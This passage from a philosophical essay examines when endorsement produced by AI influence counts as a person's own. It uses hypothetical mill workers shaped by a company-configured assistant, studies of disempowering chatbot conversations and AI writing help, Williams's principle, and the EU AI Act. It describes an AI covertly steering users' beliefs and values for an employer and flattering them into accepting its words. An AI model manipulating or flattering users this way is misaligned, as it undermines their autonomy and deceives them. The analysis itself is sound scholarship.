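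The part of the definition about beliefs goes beyond the procedural tests of Frankfurt and Christman, since it depends on whether a person's beliefs are true. The other two parts are content-neutral, because they compare her judgements and actions with her own values. The definition would count Grace as disempowered if her picture of unions is false, and Joan because she is wrong about her own motives. Marta is harder to count as disempowered, because her judgements are authentic to the values she has now. Sharma and colleagues define values as guiding principles that hold across many situations, as opposed to passing preferences, and after two years loyalty is such a principle for Marta.

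The study covered 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, AI models read and rated the conversations. Because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values, the ratings mostly concern disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of the three outcomes. For value judgements, the sign of this potential is a user handing moral questions over to the chatbot.

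Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, and each of the other two kinds appeared in between 0.01 and 0.1 percent. At a hundred million conversations a day, 0.076 percent would be 76,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

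In the conversations that could distort value judgements, users typically asked for verdicts on themselves and people close to them, such as whether they had been wrong or whether a partner was manipulating them. The chatbot often gave these verdicts, calling people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and saying that the user should leave, and users rarely disagreed. Marta asks similar questions about the foreman and her colleague.

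The potential for distortion is still far from a change in someone's standards. The researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone for two years. There is also no evidence that anyone configured Claude to promote a particular value, as the mill company did with its assistant. The researchers found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 percent, but no confirmed distortion of value judgements. They warn against reading much into this last result, because their method could detect such a distortion only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation, which Marta would never do.

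### Approval and regret

Users of Claude can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues rated, in the same way, more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general.

Among conversations in which distortion seemed to have actually occurred, those where users adopted false beliefs still received more approval than average. Those where users made value judgements or acted against their own values received much less. The researchers attribute this low approval to regret, which is often among the signs of these distortions. Some users sent a partner or relative a message the chatbot had written, then wrote that it "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

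The second result is less informative than it looks. If researchers identify a harm partly by the user's regret, they will naturally find dissatisfied users. This group leaves out users who acted against their values and never noticed, and nobody knows how they would have rated their conversations. The false beliefs, which the researchers could recognise without any regret, give some idea, because most of the users who adopted them went on believing them.

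Marta's case shows why regret cannot reveal influence that has fully succeeded. She could express regret about her refusal only if she still held a value that the refusal violates, attributed the change in herself to the assistant, and said so where somebody could record it. She has nothing to regret if the assistant has replaced that value, and she will not attribute the change to the assistant if it has given her another explanation, as it did for Joan. Regret therefore appears mainly where influence was incomplete or somebody later exposed it.

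Measuring harm by counting regrets can make a more persuasive assistant look less harmful. Suppose that an early version of the assistant turns 100 workers against the union and 30 of them later regret it. A more persuasive version turns 200 against the union, and 10 regret it. By this measure the harm has fallen by two-thirds, although the assistant has influenced twice as many workers. An assistant with no influence at all would also produce a low count.

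When regret does appear, it is worth taking seriously, but it can mislead. Someone who sends a message the chatbot drafted and gets a cold reply may decide the message was not really hers, even though she would have happily claimed it if the reply had been warm.

The higher approval for conversations with potential is also limited as evidence. People choose whether to rate a conversation, each rating applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply. A thumbs up shows that someone liked a conversation, not that they accepted a preference on reflection.

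Developers might still produce such conversations unintentionally by training chatbots on what people like. Many use a preference model, which scores possible replies by how much people would favour them. The researchers used AI to generate 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each from a Claude model, and used a standard preference model to choose among them. On these artificial prompts, choosing the highest-scoring replies did not make disempowering ones much more or less common, so the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor reliably discouraged them.

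### Accepting somebody else's words

Joan's relief depends on recognising herself in a paragraph she did not write. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, found that people do this readily. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with three political propositions. For each one, they also listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. An AI model then used one of these answers to write its own paragraph, which the researchers asked participants to edit until it reflected their opinion.

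Writers changed the AI paragraph only 23 percent of the time, mostly in small ways. In 63 percent of cases, they preferred it to the one they had written themselves. Convenience is unlikely to explain this, because they had already done the writing. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI paragraph, they said it was because it reflected their opinion better than their own words.

More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing whether a model had been involved. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI paragraphs made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident. The writers had generally said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. They were much happier to look clearer and better informed, and the AI paragraphs did that too.

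To find out whether writers were unaware of these effects, Röttger and colleagues repeated the procedure with 669 new writers. Some saw a notice before editing and again before choosing. Depending on the group, it said that AI tends to change people's writing in ways that earlier writers had disliked, in ways they had liked, or both. None of the notices reliably changed how often people edited the AI paragraph or preferred it. The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain the preference.

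That conclusion may be too strong. The notice described what AI *tends* to do, and a writer could believe it but still think her own paragraph was fine. A more direct test would show her how readers rated that paragraph. The result still matters for Christman's later test, because an observer might try to meet the requirement of an adequate history with a general statement, such as "The company's assistant tends to favour the company". Joan could accept that statement and still keep her paragraph.

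On a more charitable reading of the study, some of the writers who said that the AI paragraph reflected their opinion better may also have been right. The researchers compared readers' impressions of the AI paragraph with their impressions of the writer's own paragraph, and neither impression is a direct measure of the writer's actual opinion. Someone who writes awkwardly may look less sure of herself than she is. AI paragraphs changed readers' impressions most where the writer's own paragraph had made a weak impression, as one would expect if the AI helped some people get their point across.

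Another experiment in the same paper suggests that this may not explain everything. The researchers trained models to predict how extreme a paragraph would seem and used them to choose AI paragraphs that stayed close to the writer's own stance. This more than halved the effect on how extreme writers seemed. But writers then preferred the AI paragraph in 49 percent of cases, down from 59 percent. The selected paragraphs also made writers look less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the usual AI paragraphs did, which probably explains the drop. People seem to have recognised themselves more readily in flattering paragraphs than in accurate ones. Joan's paragraph also flatters her, since it says she weighed the dues against the wages when she was really afraid of the foreman.

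However, the writers in this study judged a text about a policy, not an account of how they had come to hold their view, and the researchers did not test whether the writers' opinions changed afterwards. Joan's case combines this study's finding with those of Jakesch and colleagues and the choice-blindness researchers, and nobody seems to have tested the combination.

### What a direct test would need

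In Grace's case, Hackenburg and colleagues already have the early survey and the record of influence that an investigator at the mill would have to put together. They would only need to add the last step of telling participants what instructions the AI system had received and asking whether the new opinion still feels like their own. Hardly any experiments on AI persuasion include second-order questions like this.

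To study a case like Marta's, researchers would have to measure what people value before and after many months of using an assistant, with half of them using one that leans towards a particular value. The experiment would be long and expensive, and there is a good ethical reason not to run the most informative version, because it might change participants' values and leave them glad of the change.

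Joan's case is easier to study. An experiment could take people who have changed their minds and give some of them a flattering AI-written explanation of why, and others a plain list of what they had read and when. If the flattering explanation made people more likely to stand by the new opinion, the AI system would have produced some of the endorsement that Christman's later test relies on. At a real mill, the company would own the records needed for the plain list.

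## Rules for discounting endorsement that the influencer produced

Grace, Marta and Joan are all comfortable having refused the union card, so the company could cite their contentment if anyone accused it of dominating them. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a principle that rules out this kind of defence, which is that people's acceptance of a power does not help to justify it if that power produced the acceptance.

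### Williams's principle

Williams stated the principle in *Realism and Moralism in Political Theory*, an essay that Goodin and Pettit reprint in *Contemporary Political Philosophy* (2019). He asked what distinguishes a legitimate state from successful domination. People need a state to protect them from one another, so a state that simply terrorises them is part of the problem it should solve. States usually also claim that people would be wrong to resist. Williams thought that a state making this claim owes each of its subjects a justification, and that its power to coerce them cannot be that justification.

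Williams argued that subjects' acceptance of a state's justification for its power "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power" in question, since that power can drill people into accepting what the state tells them. He called this the critical theory principle, after a tradition of social criticism that tries to free people from beliefs produced this way. He thought that people who accept racist or sexist justifications of their own disadvantage are an easy case for the principle.

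The principle only removes a piece of evidence. A state may still have a good justification when its subjects' acceptance does not count, and those subjects may be sincere. At the mill, the company could no longer cite Marta's contentment, but nobody would gain the right to sign the card for her. The principle is therefore less dangerous than a test that the worker herself can fail.

*Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) quotes a fuller version from Williams's earlier book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Williams imagines disadvantaged people questioning their beliefs step by step. They think the system is just because their instructors taught them so, and they trust the instructors because the system gives them authority. Then they ask whether they have any independent way of assessing that authority. If they discover that somebody's power is the "sole reason" they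 accept a claim, they no longer have a reason to accept it. Aytac reads this as a ban on circular reasoning, like trusting a witness because he says he is honest. Williams admitted that this self-questioning was artificial, and in practice an observer usually has to imagine it for them.

### What "produced by" means

Williams thought the principle was sound but that it was hard to decide when power has "produced" acceptance in the relevant sense. If power need only be one of the causes, the principle discounts almost all acceptance, because states run the schools where people learn to read the arguments for and against the state. It discounts almost none if power must be the only cause, since few people believe anything for only one reason.

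In *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Newey describes the question as whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. This counterfactual test brings back Benton's doubts about imagining people without the power that shaped them. It also gives the wrong answer when another cause would have produced the same attitude. Suppose the company's hypnotist turns a worker against unions a week before her father, whom she always believes, would have done so. She would have refused the union card anyway, but the hypnotist still caused her refusal.

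A power can also win acceptance by behaving well. If the company puts guards on all its looms and the workers think better of it, its control over the mill has produced their approval, since nobody else could have fitted the guards. It would be absurd to ignore that approval, because the workers can see for themselves the guards and whether they prevent injuries, without relying on the company's word. Under the most workable reading of "produced by", therefore, acceptance does not count if nothing would support it once people set aside everything they know only from the power itself. An observer can apply this test without deciding whether the power deserves acceptance.

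Aytac thinks that Williams's principle still discounts too much acceptance. Imagine a ruler who discriminates against a minority. The majority come to identify with her as one of their own and accept her rule out of group loyalty. Her power has produced their acceptance, and their reasoning is poor, but she has not coerced them. Aytac compares them to a citizen who hears that the police have arrested an attacker and becomes careless about walking home at night. The police have influenced the citizen without dominating her. Aytac would therefore discount acceptance only if the ruler has also exercised the power, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept her rule. Aytac would still discount acceptance produced by censorship, because a ruler who silences the press controls what readers can know and usually knows what they are missing.

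The amendment helps decide who is dominated, but it weakens the principle as a rule about evidence. If the ruler cites the majority's approval to show that her treatment of the minority is legitimate, the minority can object that her mistreatment of them produced that approval. This objection is good whether or not the majority are victims too.

### Endorsement that survives disclosure

Williams's phrase about discovering the "sole reason" for a belief suggests a simple rule, that a person's endorsement counts if it would survive her learning how the influencer produced it. This rule discounts endorsement produced by influence that works only while it is secret, such as the single frames of ice cream in Crisp's example.

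The rule also excludes some harmless influence. Suppose the mill uses a film to teach new workers to keep their hands away from the looms, and the company tested several versions and chose the most frightening one. A worker who learns how the film was chosen may feel manipulated and take the warning less seriously. Her caution then fails the rule, although everything in the film was true.

The rule requires no judgement about what she wants, but somebody has to decide which facts about the influence to tell her, and often only the influencer knows them. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff 2025) discusses Facebook's feature "Why am I seeing this ad?". For a bath bomb advertisement, the explanation listed the user's interest in haircare pages and her visits to personal care websites, but not why the advertisement appeared at that moment. A company can therefore tell the truth about its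 influence and leave out the part that would have made people object. General disclosures may not achieve much either, since the notices about AI writing in the study by Röttger and colleagues did not reliably change people's choices.

### Influence that works through reasons

In 1974, Lukes could not decide whether rational persuasion is a form of power. It seems to be one because A causes B to think or do something that B otherwise would not. But B also accepts A's reasons autonomously, so one might say that the reasons, rather than A, changed B's mind. Lukes suspected a deep conflict between explaining what people do by its causes and treating them as autonomous. Many people treat rational persuasion as compatible with autonomy, and count endorsement as a person's own if the influence worked by giving her reasons.

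This rule excludes hypnosis, subliminal messages and sheer repetition. It also excludes most of what parents do with small children, and many appeals to emotion that seem innocent. Graff borrows an example from Robert Noggle in which someone describes starving children in Rwanda so vividly that the listener feels sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. The vividness may help the listener appreciate a reason to donate, though it is not itself a reason.

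The rule is also too permissive. In *Wrongful rational persuasion online*, Mitchell and Douglas (2024) argue that rational persuasion can be wrong *pro tanto*, that is, wrong unless something outweighs it. They identify features that make manipulation and paternalism wrong and find the same features in clear cases of rational persuasion, and they think such cases are especially likely online. So an influencer cannot defend himself merely by pointing out that he gave reasons, though his listener's conclusion may still be her own. Someone who presses a widow at the funeral with excellent arguments for selling her house behaves badly, but she may still decide to sell for her own reasons.

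Graff explains how good reasons can undermine autonomy. A woman intends to spend her evenings learning French. A social media site shows her photographs of friends at parties, which make her dissatisfied with her own life. It then shows her an advertisement for a concert, because its algorithm has learned that people like her click on such advertisements in this mood. She buys two tickets. She would enjoy the concert, so she has a reason to go, but that reason does not fit what she has decided to do with her evenings. One concert hardly matters, but if the site does this whenever she logs in, her commitments no longer determine how she spends a large part of her life. It makes little difference whether the site caused her mood or detected it.

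Graff therefore requires that an autonomous person be able to act for good reasons, and that the reasons she acts for cohere with her commitments and plans. The coherence requirement does not restrict what she may be committed to. It could exclude harmless influence that goes against a commitment she ought to reconsider, but Graff allows people to revise their commitments in light of experience. The test is whether the influence leads her to reconsider learning French or just keeps her from doing it.

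Graff leaves open what a reason is, and the answer determines whether the other requirement involves a judgement of content. Williams held elsewhere that people have reason to do what they would want to do after deliberating rationally. On his view, an observer only needs to know what the woman wants and whether she has deliberated well. Derek Parfit thought that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone wants, so an observer who follows him has to evaluate her wants directly.

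Theorists more often express the concern about reasons by distinguishing persuasion from manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), for example, separates manipulation from persuasion, coercion, deception and nudging. Graff avoids the term "manipulation" because the standard definitions require an intention to manipulate, which is hard to find in a social media company. The company carefully controls its official statements, its employees may not have foreseen the effect, and philosophers disagree about whether an algorithm can intend anything.

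Graff proposes instead that online influence is *pro tanto* wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain from it. A landlord who exposes tenants to asbestos has wronged them even if nobody can show which of them became ill because of it. The proposal fits the mill case, where an experiment can estimate how many workers the newspaper has turned against unions but cannot identify them. Graff offers no sharp criterion for individual cases, so the proposal is more useful for holding the company responsible than for deciding whether Ruth's opinion is her own.

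### Reflection away from the influencer

Another approach ignores how the influence worked and requires the person to reconsider while away from it. Some laws already do something like this. The European Union gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online. In the United States, the National Labor Relations Board in 1953 barred employers and unions from giving campaign speeches to assembled workers on company time in the 24 hours before a vote on a union. Both rules apply regardless of what people eventually choose.

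Such rules exclude endorsement that lasts only while the influencer is present. Such endorsement does exist, since the effect of the AI conversations studied by Hackenburg and colleagues had largely faded when the researchers asked again months later. But many people think best with those who influence them, such as a spouse, a teacher or an old friend. If the rules excluded every opinion that someone has discussed only with the person who suggested it, they would discount much ordinary good judgement.

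Finding a place away from the influence can also be difficult. In a company town, the worker's neighbours read the same newspaper. If she spends a month with her sister in a union town, she gets away from the company but comes under a new influence, much as Benton warned. An observer can reduce the problem by having her think about it in several places and seeing whether her answer stays the same. With AI systems, several assistants may run on the same underlying model, so someone who checks one chatbot's advice with another may not get an independent opinion.

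### Remaining able to revise

The last rule discounts endorsement if the influencer has left the person unable to change her mind. It excludes endorsement produced by a hypnotist who tells his subject to ignore whatever she later learns, and it also excludes an addict's craving. Mele and Christman both use versions of this rule, but they apply it only to desires that the person wants to lose.

If the rule covered every desire, it would exclude some of the attachments that people value most. A mother who could not stop loving her son does not lack autonomy on that account, even if her own parents deliberately raised her to be devoted to her family.

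The rule is neutral about content in principle, but it is hard to observe an ability that someone is not using. A worker who hears good evidence in favour of unions and still refuses to sign a union card may be incapable of changing her mind, or she may just be unpersuaded. An observer can try to tell which by asking her beforehand what would change her mind. Suppose she says she would think again if a union had made a nearby mill safer. If the observer then shows her accident records that show this and she finds one excuse after another, she has failed by a standard she set herself. The method does not work for someone who answers that nothing would change her mind, as many people would say about their religion.

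### The rules applied to the company's assistant

| Rule | Grace | Marta | Joan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Williams's principle | Discounted if all her grounds came from the assistant | Probably discounted | Discounted |
| Survives disclosure | Only if the claims hold up | Probably | Only if the company leaves out the foreman |
| Worked through reasons | Yes, if she weighed the claims | Mostly not | No |
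| Reflected away from the influencer | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
| Able to revise | Yes | Unclear | Yes |

Williams wrote about coercive power, and nobody forced the workers to use the assistant, so on a strict reading his principle covers only Joan, whose refusal began with the foreman's hint about her husband's job. The table uses a broader reading, on which secretly controlling what workers learn also counts. Aytac's treatment of censorship only partly supports this reading, because a censor controls what people learn by coercing the press, whereas the company only gave away an app.

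All three women could meet the requirement of reflection by putting their phones in a drawer for three months. Grace's opinion might fade. Joan would see the foreman every morning and might remember why she refused. But Marta would keep her new standards and be just as proud of her loyalty afterward. She would then satisfy the rule about reflection and probably the one about disclosure. She would still fail the rule about reasons, because the assistant shaped her mostly with praise and blame. She would probably also fail Williams's principle, because all the support for her new standards came from the assistant. It would remain unclear whether she could revise them.

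Neither failure is a secure reason to discount Marta's endorsement, because her grandmother probably taught her to be honest in the same way. But Marta could see who was praising her for honesty and roughly why, whereas the company hid its purpose from her when she could still have objected. By the time anyone tells her, the influence has already changed how she reacts to being told. In cases like hers, it is better to require the influencer to disclose its purpose from the first day than to test the worker's reaction to disclosure two years later.

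### A ban that also requires harm

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act places a duty of this kind on the influencer. It has applied since February 2025, and it prohibits supplying or using an AI system if all of the following are true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
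3. As a result, people take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to somebody else.

The first three conditions are procedural because they concern how the system works and what people would have decided without it. They resemble Dworkin's procedural independence with a counterfactual added. Under the Act's preamble, the techniques can count even if people know about them but cannot resist them, so disclosure is not always a defence. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 leave lawful persuasion outside the ban.

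The fourth condition is substantive. Suppose the mill is in the European Union and Grace's case comes before a regulator. If the regulator finds that the company's secret configuration was deceptive and that Grace would otherwise have joined the union, it must then decide whether staying out harms her significantly. It can compare wages and injuries at mills with and without unions, but if the company would have closed the mill rather than bargain, the regulator has to weigh a risk of injury against the loss of a job. That requires a judgment about her real interests, which a procedural test was meant to avoid.

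If the organiser's AI assistant used the same methods to get a worker to sign the card, and joining was good for her, the organiser would not have broken this rule, though other laws might apply. Both assistants treat the workers' judgement equally badly, but only one breaks the rule. The Act also covers decisions rather than values, so the change in Marta's standards matters only if it leads to harmful decisions.

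There are still good reasons to require harm. Fines for prohibited practices can reach 35 million euros or, for large companies, 7 percent of worldwide turnover if that is more. Without the requirement, regulators would have to decide which of countless slanted product recommendations are manipulative enough to ban. Judging harm is also less paternalist here than in a test of the worker's own autonomy, because the regulator uses that judgement to stop the company and leaves her free to refuse the card.

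### Limits on how far a system may shift preferences

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, want to build limits on influence into AI systems. They argue that AI systems inevitably shape what people want, so developers should govern that influence instead of treating people's preferences as fixed targets. They sketch a mathematical model in which a person's preferences change along with her beliefs and the world. In it, the system may improve her well-being only in ways that satisfy several constraints.

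One constraint is reflective endorsement. The person must not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end of the period. Marta passes, for the same reason that she passes the disclosure test. Another constraint is inner coherence, which limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Joan's conflict between her fear and her wish to join counts against the assistant while it lasts, so the paragraph that talks her out of the wish improves the assistant's score. A constraint on factual error would help Grace, since it forbids the system from making her beliefs about unions less accurate. It would help Joan only if it also covered her beliefs about her own motives. Kanwal and Tran also want a system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

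Marta's best protection is bounded influence, which does not rely on her opinion at all. It compares her expected preferences with those she would have had under some baseline:

gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences with the system and under the baseline

Each of these gaps must stay below one limit, and their sum over the whole period must stay below another. Suppose the importance of loyalty to Marta is 40 out of 100 on her first day with the assistant and would have stayed there without it. With the assistant, it rises by one point a month. After two years the gap is 24 points, and the monthly gaps add up to 300. If no gap may exceed 10 points, the assistant breaks the rule in the eleventh month, even if Marta is happy by then.

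Kanwal and Tran describe the limit on each gap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula does not restrict speed. An assistant that raised Marta's loyalty by 10 points overnight and then stopped would never exceed the limit, and its gaps over two years would add up to only 240. To restrict speed, the formula would have to compare each gap with the previous one.

Bounded influence also excludes harmless changes. A pupil whose AI tutor gives her a passion for mathematics may end up far from where she would otherwise have been. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline in education. The choice of baseline nearly decides the result at the mill. The company's assistant may have shifted opinions a great deal compared with having no assistant, but hardly at all compared with ten more years of the company's newspaper.

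Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence, since a system may then need to change those preferences to protect people's agency. Somebody has to decide which preferences these are. The system is also supposed to improve well-being, which includes what Kanwal and Tran call objective dimensions of human flourishing. Their constraints are mostly procedural, but like the AI Act's, they depend on a view of what is good for people. The proposal is still a sketch that leaves open the limits, the baseline and the method of measuring preferences. If the mill company deployed such a system, the company would set all three.
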